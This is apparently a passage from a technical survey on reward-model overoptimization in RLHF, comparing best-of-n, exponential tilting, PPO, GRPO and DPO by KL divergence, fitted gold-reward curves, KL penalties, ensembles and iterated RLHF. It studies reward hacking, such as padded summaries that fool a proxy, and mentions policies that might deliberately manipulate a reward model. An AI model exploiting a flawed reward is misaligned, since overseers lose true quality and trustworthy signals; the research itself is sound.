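Best-of-n comes closest to the optimal policy when the goal is win rate against the reference policy. A policy's win rate equals the average rank of its responses, where rank $u$ runs from 0 to 1 among the reference policy's responses. The optimal policy therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$ for some constant $c$. Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below the optimal policy's at equal KL. The gap is largest at $n=2$, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy about 67.6%.

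*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which gets closer still to the tilted policy by making the number of draws random. It draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, with mean $\mu$, and returns the best. This multiplies the probability of a response at rank $u$ by $(\mu u+1)e^{\mu(u-1)}$, an exponential times a linear term. In a numerical check with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson needed at most 0.007 nats more KL than the tilted policy with the same average reward. Ordinary best-of-n needs about 0.02 nats more than the tilted policy at $n=2$ and less than 0.001 more at $n=100$.

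Assuming evenly spread rewards is convenient because any continuous reward can be converted into ranks. But tilting by rank produces a different policy from tilting by the original reward, so the 0.007 nats figure doesn't necessarily hold for average reward.

For average reward, Mroueh bounds the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy whose KL budget is $\log n$, assuming that rewards lie between $-M$ and $M$. One factor in the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, but another, $e^{2M/\beta}$, grows with $n$ because a larger KL budget requires a smaller $\beta$. With rewards spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$ and $n=100$, the two policies are very close, but the bound exceeds $10^{100}$ nats and so is too loose to show this.

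*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a more useful guarantee for soft best-of-n with temperature $\beta$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the tilted policy to soft best-of-n is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\beta)/n$. With 1,000 draws, this bound is 0.04 nats at $\beta=0.2$ but 5.5 nats at $\beta=0.1$, so it becomes weaker as $\beta$ falls and the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

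The same paper has an example in which ordinary best-of-n does poorly. A model gives three answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.42 nats and an average reward of 0.24, while the tilted policy at the same KL reaches 0.32. Best-of-4 uses only the order of the rewards, so much of its KL comes from making the second answer more likely, even though that answer is barely better than the first. Best-of-n matches the tilted policy at equal KL only at about 50 draws. Something similar could happen with language models if a reward model gave nearly all responses a low score and a rare kind a very high one.

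### The Gaussian case

If proxy rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the frontier has a simple formula. Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is $K = \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mu = \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

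One can also prove directly that no policy does better. Since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ is never negative, the rearranged objective implies, for any policy at KL divergence $K$ and any $\beta>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mu \;\le\; \beta K + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r-\mu)/\beta}\big] \;=\; \beta K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The right side is smallest at $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For rewards with lighter tails than a normal distribution, the last equality becomes "at most" and the bound still holds. Mroueh stresses that only the tails of the reward under the reference policy matter here, so a better training algorithm can't beat the bound. Researchers plot reward against $d=\sqrt{K}$ because the frontier is then a straight line for normally distributed rewards.

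Best-of-n's expected gain in this case is the expected maximum of $n$ normal variables.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | Best-of-n gain | Highest possible gain at that KL | KL at which tilting matches best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 1.56 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ | 3.14 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 5.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85σ | 4.05σ | 7.42 |

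At equal KL, best-of-n gets 91% to 95% of the possible gain. Over this range, it needs up to 0.8 nats more KL than the optimal policy to reach the same gain, so a difference of half a nat between best-of-n and a well-trained policy would not be surprising.

The two policies differ even though their average rewards are similar. Tilting keeps the standard deviation of the scores at $\sigma$, while best-of-1,000 reduces it to about $0.35\sigma$. By the equation for how far a policy falls short of the optimum, best-of-100 is 0.49 nats from the tilted policy at the same KL, and best-of-1,000 is 0.67 nats away.

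Averaging over prompts adds another gap. Best-of-n uses about the same KL on every prompt, but tilting with a single $\beta$ uses more on prompts where rewards vary widely and there is more to gain. If $\sigma$ is 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, this difference alone raises the highest possible average gain by 12%.

### Measured distance from the frontier

Real reward distributions aren't exactly normal, so Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the frontier without that assumption. They proved that the gain from tilting equals $\beta$ times the sum of the reverse and forward KL. For normal rewards, the two KLs are equal and the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. They also showed how to estimate the whole frontier before training by drawing responses from the reference policy and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$.

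The comparison covered two tasks, with 10,000 responses per prompt: summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and responding safely to harmful requests with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n, with $n$ up to 10,000, lay on or near the frontier throughout. PPO, GRPO and DPO were well below it at every KL divergence tested, even though the plots show the best run from a large hyperparameter sweep.

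The estimated frontier is least reliable at high KL. Reweighting 10,000 responses can't produce a KL divergence above 9.2 nats or a reward above that of the best response in the pool, so the estimate there is probably too low. This could make best-of-n look closer to the frontier than it is at very large $n$, but correcting the estimate would widen the gap between the trained policies and the frontier.

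PPO and GRPO optimized the plotted reward, so for them the result points to imperfect optimization. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that these methods may use too few samples per prompt, but don't establish the cause. DPO's shortfall is harder to interpret because DPO never optimized that reward. The experiments had no gold judge, so they don't show where any of the methods begins to overoptimize.

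### When gold reward rises without a peak

To predict gold reward, one has to say how it is related to the proxy. Suppose the two are jointly normal under the reference policy, with correlation $\rho$, and that a method selects responses only by their proxy score. The expected gold reward is then a straight-line function of the proxy score. A response that is one standard deviation above average on the proxy is on average $\rho$ standard deviations above average in gold reward. At KL divergence $K$, tilting therefore gives a gold gain of

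$$\rho\,\sigma_{\text{gold}}\sqrt{2K}$$

With $\rho=0.6$, best-of-1,000 gains 3.24 standard deviations on the proxy but only 1.94 in gold reward. This shrinkage is regressional error, which arises because selecting the highest scores partly selects for positive errors. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The gold gain still rises with $K$ whenever $\rho$ is positive, so if only gold reward matters, the proxy is worth optimizing further even though it overstates every improvement.

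Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare a policy tilted by the proxy with one tilted by the gold reward at the same $\beta$. Their formula for the loss in gold reward contains the factor $e^{\mathcal{N}/\beta}$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the proxy's error on a response. An error of 2 makes a response about 7 times as likely at $\beta=1$ and about 3,000 times as likely at $\beta=0.25$, relative to responses without an error. They attribute the rise and fall in gold reward to this exponential growth.

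The factor $e^{\mathcal{N}/\beta}$ isn't enough by itself to reduce gold reward. If the error is statistically independent of the gold reward, the factor boosts good and bad responses alike, and the formula gives a loss of exactly zero. The policy then reaches the same gold reward at a higher KL, but gold reward still rises as $\beta$ falls. This holds for any distribution of independent errors as long as the average of $e^{\mathcal{N}/\beta}$ is finite. Heavy-tailed errors are the exception, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in two reward models.

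### Error that worsens in the tail

For a tilted policy, the derivative of average gold reward with respect to $1/\beta$ is the covariance between gold and proxy reward among that policy's responses. Average gold reward rises while this covariance is positive and peaks where it reaches zero. If the two rewards are jointly normal, tilting doesn't change the covariance, so there is no peak. A decline requires a proxy that ranks ordinary responses mostly correctly but ranks the highest-scoring ones in the wrong order, as a reward model that overrates padded summaries does.

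A small calculation shows what such tail error does. Let $z$ be a response's proxy score in standard deviations above the mean, and suppose the expected gold reward is $0.6z-0.1z^2$. Up to $z=3$ a higher score means a better response, and beyond that a worse one. Only one response in 740 from the reference policy scores above 3, so a test on randomly drawn pairs would almost never reveal the problem. A policy tilted to KL divergence $K$ has an average $z$ of $\sqrt{2K}$ and a gold gain of

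$$0.6\sqrt{2K}-0.1\,(2K)$$

The gain peaks at 0.90 at 4.5 nats and returns to zero at 18 nats. As a function of $d$, it is a linear term minus a quadratic term, the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n curves.

Best-of-n with the same proxy peaks at an $n$ of about 500, or 5.2 nats, with a gain of 0.99. At that KL the tilted policy gains 0.89. Best-of-n does slightly worse on the proxy but better in gold reward, because its scores vary less and fewer of them lie far beyond 3. The two methods' peaks are 0.7 nats apart in this example. So methods with nearly the same proxy curve can have somewhat different gold curves, and one can peak later even if both use the same proxy and neither has a flaw in its training.

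A theorem by Khalaf and colleagues states that under best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and tilting, the average of any bounded gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The theorem therefore allows gold reward to improve steadily, although Khalaf and colleagues call the result the inevitability of reward hacking, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite it as proof that gold reward must decline.

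The theorem is also too strong as stated. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses whose proxy rank is between 60% and 70% or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, average gold reward is 0.10 at $n=1$, 0.13 at $n=2$, 0.03 at $n=10$ and 0.63 at $n=1{,}000$, so it rises, falls and rises again. A single peak is guaranteed if expected gold reward rises and then falls only once as proxy score increases. That is plausible for a flaw like padding, but a reward model with several flaws could produce a more complicated curve.

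### Guarantees for best-of-n with an imperfect proxy

If we know only that the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is $e$, the chi-squared bound allows its average error on best-of-n's responses to be as large as about $e\sqrt{n/2}$. With $e=0.2\sigma$ and $n=1{,}000$, that is $4.5\sigma$, more than the $3.24\sigma$ proxy gain in the Gaussian case. This worst-case error grows like $\sqrt{n}$, while the gain grows only like $\sqrt{\log n}$, so at large $n$ a small error on the reference policy's responses no longer guarantees any improvement.

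According to Aminian and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n overoptimizes when $n$ is large and the reward model's estimation error is fixed. This is a worst-case result, in which the errors fall where selection does the most harm.

Aminian and colleagues prove a different bound, on regret, meaning the gap between the best achievable gold reward and the gold reward that best-of-n gets. Their bound has a part that vanishes as $n$ grows and a part that doesn't depend on $n$:

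$$\text{regret} \;\le\; e_{\max}\big(\sqrt{C_{\text{proxy}}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{gold}}}\big) + 2R\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log\Big(1+\tfrac{C_{\text{proxy}}-1}{n}\Big)}$$

Here $e_{\max}$ is the proxy's largest error on any response, and $R$ is the highest possible reward. $C_{\text{proxy}}$ is one divided by the reference policy's probability of generating a response with the top proxy score, and $C_{\text{gold}}$ is the same for the top gold score.

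This bound falls as $n$ grows, whereas Huang and colleagues' result is a reason to avoid large $n$. The two are compatible because Aminian and colleagues assume a limit on the largest error, which is a much stronger assumption than a limit on the average error. The assumption is also hard to use. If the top responses have a probability of one in a million and rewards run from 0 to 1, the bound is uninformative unless the largest error is below 0.0005. A language model's best responses are usually far rarer than that.

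Their experiment is more informative about practice. A 1-billion-parameter model answered adversarial prompts, a strong or a weak reward model chose among the answers, and a language model judged the results. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large $n$, and soft best-of-n reduced the damage. The selection procedure was the same in both conditions, so the point at which best-of-n starts to overoptimize depends on the reward model as well as the KL divergence.

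### How the amount of preference data limits the peak

The error of a proxy depends partly on how many comparisons it was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out the effect in a model where every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best response it has data on. If a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, about $2pM$ of the compared ones are candidates, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables limits the gain. Together with the KL bound this gives

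$$\text{gold gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The KL divergence limits the gain up to about $\log(pM)$ nats. Beyond that, the data limit it, and the theoretical model predicts a plateau. The model's proxy reward is the expected gold reward given the data, so the two rewards agree on average under any policy, and further optimization can't lower the average gold reward. Real reward models are less well calibrated, so with them the gold reward can decline instead of leveling off.

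To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The proxies came from a different model family than the gold model, which partly addresses Gao and colleagues' worry about reward models being too alike. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model. They applied best-of-n, with $n$ up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and exponential tilting to the same pools of responses, and recorded the highest gold gain with each method.

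Under both methods, the peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992 with best-of-n and 0.991 with tilting. This result, which used gold rewards, is the closest match in the literature to the prediction that good optimizers of the same proxy should behave alike.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. With best-of-n and the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.990. When label noise flipped about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better. The two functions are nearly linear transformations of each other for $M$ between 600 and 300,000, and each fit used only ten models. For the larger proxies with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted statistically significantly better. $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse in every case.

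Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Their tilted policy reweights existing responses, so unlike PPO and DPO, it can't drift in neutral ways or produce text that the reference policy would almost never write. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs.

If the theory is also right about where the peak falls, the useful KL budget grows like $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons add 2.3 nats. A PPO run whose reward model learned from 100,000 comparisons could then peak at a KL more than 2 nats higher than a best-of-n run whose reward model learned from 10,000, even if both methods optimized perfectly.

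## Where does gold quality peak under best-of-n and under PPO?

In experiments, gold reward peaks at a much higher KL divergence under PPO than under best-of-n. The peaks would probably be close together if both methods optimized the same proxy almost perfectly. The main evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who fitted a curve of gold reward against KL divergence for each method. Their paper plots the fitted coefficients without listing their values, so we can derive formulas for the two peaks but not their exact positions in nats. An earlier study with human raters and later experiments with open models and newer algorithms found the same rise and fall in quality, but at very different KL values.

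### The synthetic experiment

The policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers to a wide range of instructions. Most had 1.2 billion parameters, and one experiment added a policy with 6 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, of which 90,000 were used to train the proxies and 10,000 to measure their loss on unseen pairs. PPO ran without a KL penalty, except in one experiment on the penalty itself. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

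To avoid drawing fresh responses for every value of $n$, Gao and colleagues drew one pool of $N$ responses per prompt and sorted it by proxy score. The response ranked $i$-th from the bottom has the highest proxy score in a random subset of size $n$ with probability $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$, so averaging the gold scores with these probabilities as weights gives the best-of-n result for every $n$ up to $N$. However, neighboring points on the curve share most of their responses. The curve is also noisiest at high KL, where a decline would appear, because each prompt contributes only one response when $n=N$.

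Gold reward rises and then falls cleanly only when averaged over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 draws (gold score 0.48), an answer about a tornado from 100 draws (−0.34), and an answer about a pothole from 30,000 draws (0.55). Gold reward on this prompt fell and then recovered, and the gold model scored the pothole answer above the correct one.

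### Two fitted curves and their peaks

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted forms are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{PPO}} - \beta_{\text{PPO}}\log d)$$

These $\beta$ coefficients are unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found both forms empirically, not from theory. The PPO form has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right near the starting policy. They kept it because the alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

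Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form when they had data only up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. The curve then accurately predicted new gold scores up to $n=60{,}000$, or 10 nats. This is a smaller extrapolation than the sixtyfold increase in $n$ suggests, because $d$ rises only from 2.4 to 3.2. They also extrapolated the PPO curve from low to high KL, but that was a weaker test because they had already seen the data when they chose the form.

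Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients as two kinds of error. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to $d$, while gold reward starts with a lower slope, $\alpha$. They attribute this gap to regressional error, which makes the proxy overstate every improvement but does not turn it into a decline. They attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar text, which grow as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data.

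The peaks follow from setting the derivatives to zero. For best-of-n,

$$\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}}d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of $d$ at which the maximum occurs. For PPO,

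$$\alpha_{\text{PPO}} - \beta_{\text{PPO}} - \beta_{\text{PPO}}\log d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha_{\text{PPO}}/\beta_{\text{PPO}}-1}, \qquad R^* = \beta_{\text{PPO}}\,d^*$$

and the peak KL is the square of $d^*$.

Invented coefficients can illustrate these formulas. With $\alpha_{\text{bon}}=1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}}=0.25$, gold quality under best-of-n peaks at $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws. With $\alpha_{\text{PPO}}=0.5$ and $\beta_{\text{PPO}}=0.2$, gold quality under PPO peaks at $d=e^{1.5}\approx 4.5$, or about 20 nats.

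| KL (nats) | Best-of-n gold gain (invented coefficients) | PPO gold gain (invented coefficients) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 20 | out of practical reach | 0.90 (peak) |
| 50 | out of practical reach | 0.77 |
| 100 | out of practical reach | 0.39 |

Whatever the coefficients, a best-of-n curve of this form returns to zero at four times the KL where it peaks, and a PPO curve at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL where it peaks. In the example, those points are 16 nats (24 million draws) and 148 nats. So best-of-n would become impractical long before its answers were as bad as the starting policy's, whereas PPO could reach that point in one long training run.

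The position of the PPO peak is very sensitive to the fit. Lowering $\beta_{\text{PPO}}$ by 10%, from 0.20 to 0.18, moves the peak from 20 to 35 nats. A 10% cut in $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ moves the best-of-n peak only from 4 to 4.9 nats. Both curves are also flat near the top. In the example, the PPO gain stays within 5% of its maximum from about 10 to 36 nats, and the best-of-n gain does so from about 2.4 to 6 nats. Modest noise in the gold scores could therefore shift an observed PPO peak by ten nats or more.

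### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward declined less with larger proxies. Both $\beta$ coefficients fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the number of proxy parameters grew. Because a single value of $\alpha_{\text{PPO}}$ fitted every proxy size while $\beta_{\text{PPO}}$ fell, the formula puts the PPO peak at a higher KL for each larger proxy.

More preference data also gave higher gold reward and a smaller decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. One pass over four times as much data helped substantially, while four passes over the same data changed nothing, so the number of different comparisons mattered more than the amount of training. Gao and colleagues found no clean law relating the coefficients to the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues later supplied one relating the height of the best-of-n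 peak to the amount of data.

The 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked in gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same for both. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only two policy sizes, so they could have missed a gradual trend.

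They also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of size and training data, and found weak support for this. But in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which compared five reward models that differed only in their random seed, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar mismatch for generative reward models, which write out their judgments as text. Those that reason before judging did better on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy optimized against them. Validation results therefore can't replace a gold measure for locating the peak.

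### Gold reward plotted against proxy reward

PPO and best-of-n differ greatly on the KL axis partly because KL grows differently under each method. Best-of-n's KL grows with the logarithm of $n$. Each PPO step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, but Gao and colleagues still found differences. Early in training, PPO needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to get the same gold gain. Later it reached a higher gold peak than best-of-n did with the same proxy, so its extra KL was not all wasted. Gao and colleagues don't explain why, but PPO may learn to write good answers that the starting policy would almost never produce, whereas best-of-n can only choose among that policy's samples.

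Stiennon and colleagues had reported a similar pattern with human judges. When best-of-n and PPO policies had the same average proxy reward, labelers rated their summaries about equally, although the PPO policy had a higher KL divergence from the supervised model. They mention this in an appendix without showing the data, so it is unclear how many policies they compared or how precise the match was.

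The KL difference in their experiments may also be smaller than it looks. They sampled the best-of-n candidates at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely, and then calculated the KL using only $n$. That formula gives the KL from the sharpened distribution, which is probably smaller than the KL from the supervised model itself.

### Human ratings

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained PPO policies with a range of KL penalties, including one policy that reached a KL divergence of 250 nats, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, they fell further short of the reward model's predictions, until its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

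This is the best evidence that the rise and fall isn't an artifact of using a model as the judge. It also shows that the decline occurs in runs with a KL penalty. Each point comes from a separate run with its own penalty, whereas Gao and colleagues followed single runs without one.

Stiennon and colleagues don't give a peak KL, but they list the KL of several policies. With one reward model, penalty strengths of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats. The final policies, trained against later reward models, reached 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion). Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. So a PPO policy can be clearly useful at 18 nats, while best-of-n would need about 180 million draws per prompt to get that far.

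There is less human evidence on where best-of-n peaks. Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws, or 6.6 nats, selecting by each of three reward models and by ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked at a smaller $n$ and a much lower rate under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and it also seemed to fall much faster after the peak.

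### A replication with open models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeats the synthetic design with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The proxies learned from about 46,000 comparisons. In some conditions, the researchers mislabeled a quarter of these to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

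Both methods overoptimized, but the study covered very different KL ranges for them. The researchers stopped best-of-n at 12,500 draws, or 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. Most PPO runs stayed below a reported KL of 150, where the plots end. Within 8.4 nats, they found best-of-n's overoptimization hard to observe unless they added the label noise. With clean labels, best-of-n may still overoptimize, but peak late or decline too gently to see so soon after the peak.

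The reported 150 may not be 150 nats. For PPO, the study estimates KL by averaging half the squared log-ratio,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\tfrac12\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

This estimate is close to the KL divergence when the two policies are similar, but it can be far too high when they are not. If the formula is applied to whole responses, as written, a reading of 150 implies a true KL of at most $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17 nats, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. If the software instead applied it to each token and added up the results, the error could be much smaller. The study notes that its PPO and best-of-n plots have different KL scales. Its results support the shape of the PPO curve, but they can't show how many nats separate the PPO peak from the best-of-n peak.

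### Replications with GRPO

Many recent experiments use GRPO in place of PPO. For each prompt, GRPO scores a group of answers and treats the group's average as the expected score, which PPO gets from a value network. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used a variant called Dr. GRPO as the baseline for their new method. On the Reddit summarization task, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy against a proxy of the same size. The proxy was trained on 116,000 comparisons, and the gold model had 8 billion parameters.

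Gold reward peaked at around 100 nats and then declined. The policy's win rate against human-written summaries rose from 16% to a peak of 56%, but had fallen to 21% after 2,000 steps.

A peak at 100 nats is surprisingly late for summaries of at most 53 tokens, since it means an average log-ratio of almost 2 nats per token. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies, which summarized Reddit posts with a similar length limit, were at 14 and 18 nats. The two studies used different starting models, reward models, algorithms and judges, and any of these could contribute to the gap. Developers therefore can't assume that the peak KL from one set-up is a safe limit in another, even for the same task.

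Ono and colleagues repeated the baseline with other models and on a second task, following general instructions.

| Task | Policy | Win rate before GRPO | Win rate after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% |
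| Instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% |

On the instruction task, both policies ended up worse than they started. On summaries, the larger policies kept large gains. Policy size may not explain those gains, because the proxies grew along with the policies, the two largest policies had a different gold judge, and the Qwen runs lasted only 500 steps.

The amount of preference data made a large difference here too. With five times as many comparisons, the smallest policy's final win rate rose from 21% to 63%, although only one run used the larger dataset. The measured win rate also depends on the judge. With the original data, three judges gave that policy win rates of 13%, 21% and 29%.

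True reward also rises and then falls under GRPO in other domains. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports this for models trained on legal reasoning, and attributes the decline more to a change in the kind of output the policy produces than to a loss of ability.

None of these studies used a policy with more than 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about where gold quality peaks for today's leading models. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model, and the policies they tested were not that capable.

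### Does a KL penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward depended only on the KL divergence when the policy and proxy had 1.2 billion parameters each. If this holds, a KL penalty can't raise the gold peak and can only keep training from going past it. But their penalized runs did get more proxy reward at a given KL, so a penalized run would reach the same gold peak at a higher proxy score, and a developer who watched only the proxy would think that run was better.

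The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may need more steps to reach that distance. That could be true where unpenalized checkpoints are under-optimized for their KL.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* combined the scores of five reward models cautiously, using either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-n, both methods eliminated the decline in gold reward. Under PPO, they only reduced it, and eliminating it also required a KL penalty of 0.01, which did not notably lower gold reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, PPO needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to avoid the decline, and its final gold reward was much lower.

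Early stopping can explain all of this. A KL penalty of 0.2 would stop the single-model policy well short of its peak gold reward, just as ending the run too soon would. The ensemble is a better proxy, with a higher peak and a slower decline, so a weak penalty would be enough to keep the policy near the peak, where gold reward changes little with KL. Runs extended to 10,000 steps with the weak penalty stayed stable, as expected if the KL had leveled off. Testing this explanation would require comparing gold reward at the same KL under different penalties, which the ensemble study was not designed to do.

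The GRPO experiments by Ono and colleagues show how hard it is to use a penalty to stop at the right point. They tried six penalty strengths between 0 and 0.2 for the small summarization policy and kept the one with the best final win rate. That run's win rate reached 56% but ended at 21%. Stronger penalties kept the policy at lower KL but limited what it could learn. An untried value between 0.01 and 0.1 might have held the policy near its peak. Choosing the best checkpoint avoids this search, but it requires gold judgments during training.

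Ensembles did badly in the same experiments. With three reward models, the policy's win rate fell to 6%, below its starting value of 16%, and larger reward models didn't help. The ensemble's size may be part of the reason, since the earlier study found that performance dropped noticeably from four members to three. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles can't correct errors that all their members share.

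### Retraining the reward model during optimization

Developers can also try to move the peak by collecting new preferences on the current policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. This is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, or iterated RLHF. Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to predict the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds of equal length, the coefficients stay the same, and the distances add up. Each round then contributes $R_{\text{PPO}}(d/k)$, and the total is

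$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha_{\text{PPO}} - \beta_{\text{PPO}}\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,\big(\alpha_{\text{PPO}} - \beta_{\text{PPO}}\log d + \beta_{\text{PPO}}\log k\big)$$

For a fixed total distance $d$, retraining adds $\beta_{\text{PPO}}\,d\log k$ to the gold reward. If every round instead runs until its own peak, the total gain is $k$ times that of a single round. The peak KL is $k^2$ times as high, because the rounds' distances add up and KL is the square of the total distance. With the invented coefficients, four rounds would quadruple the gain and move the peak from 20 to about 320 nats. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds.

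In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of PPO with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added preferences for 1,000 instructions. Gold reward rose and overoptimization shrank from round to round, but in most configurations the gains tapered off after the third round.

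But the experiment doesn't match the formula's assumptions. The proxies improved between rounds, so the coefficients would not have stayed constant. In one of the more robust configurations, every round started from the original fine-tuned model, so the distances did not accumulate either. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data, so some of the benefit may come from having more comparisons rather than from comparing the current policy's answers.

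Ono and colleagues got a larger improvement from a related technique, which repeatedly refits the reward model as the policy drifts. With about two such updates over a training run of 300,000 samples, GRPO's final win rate on summaries was 58%, compared with 21% without them, although this was a single run. Ordinary GRPO peaked at 56% before declining, so the updates may mainly have prevented that decline.

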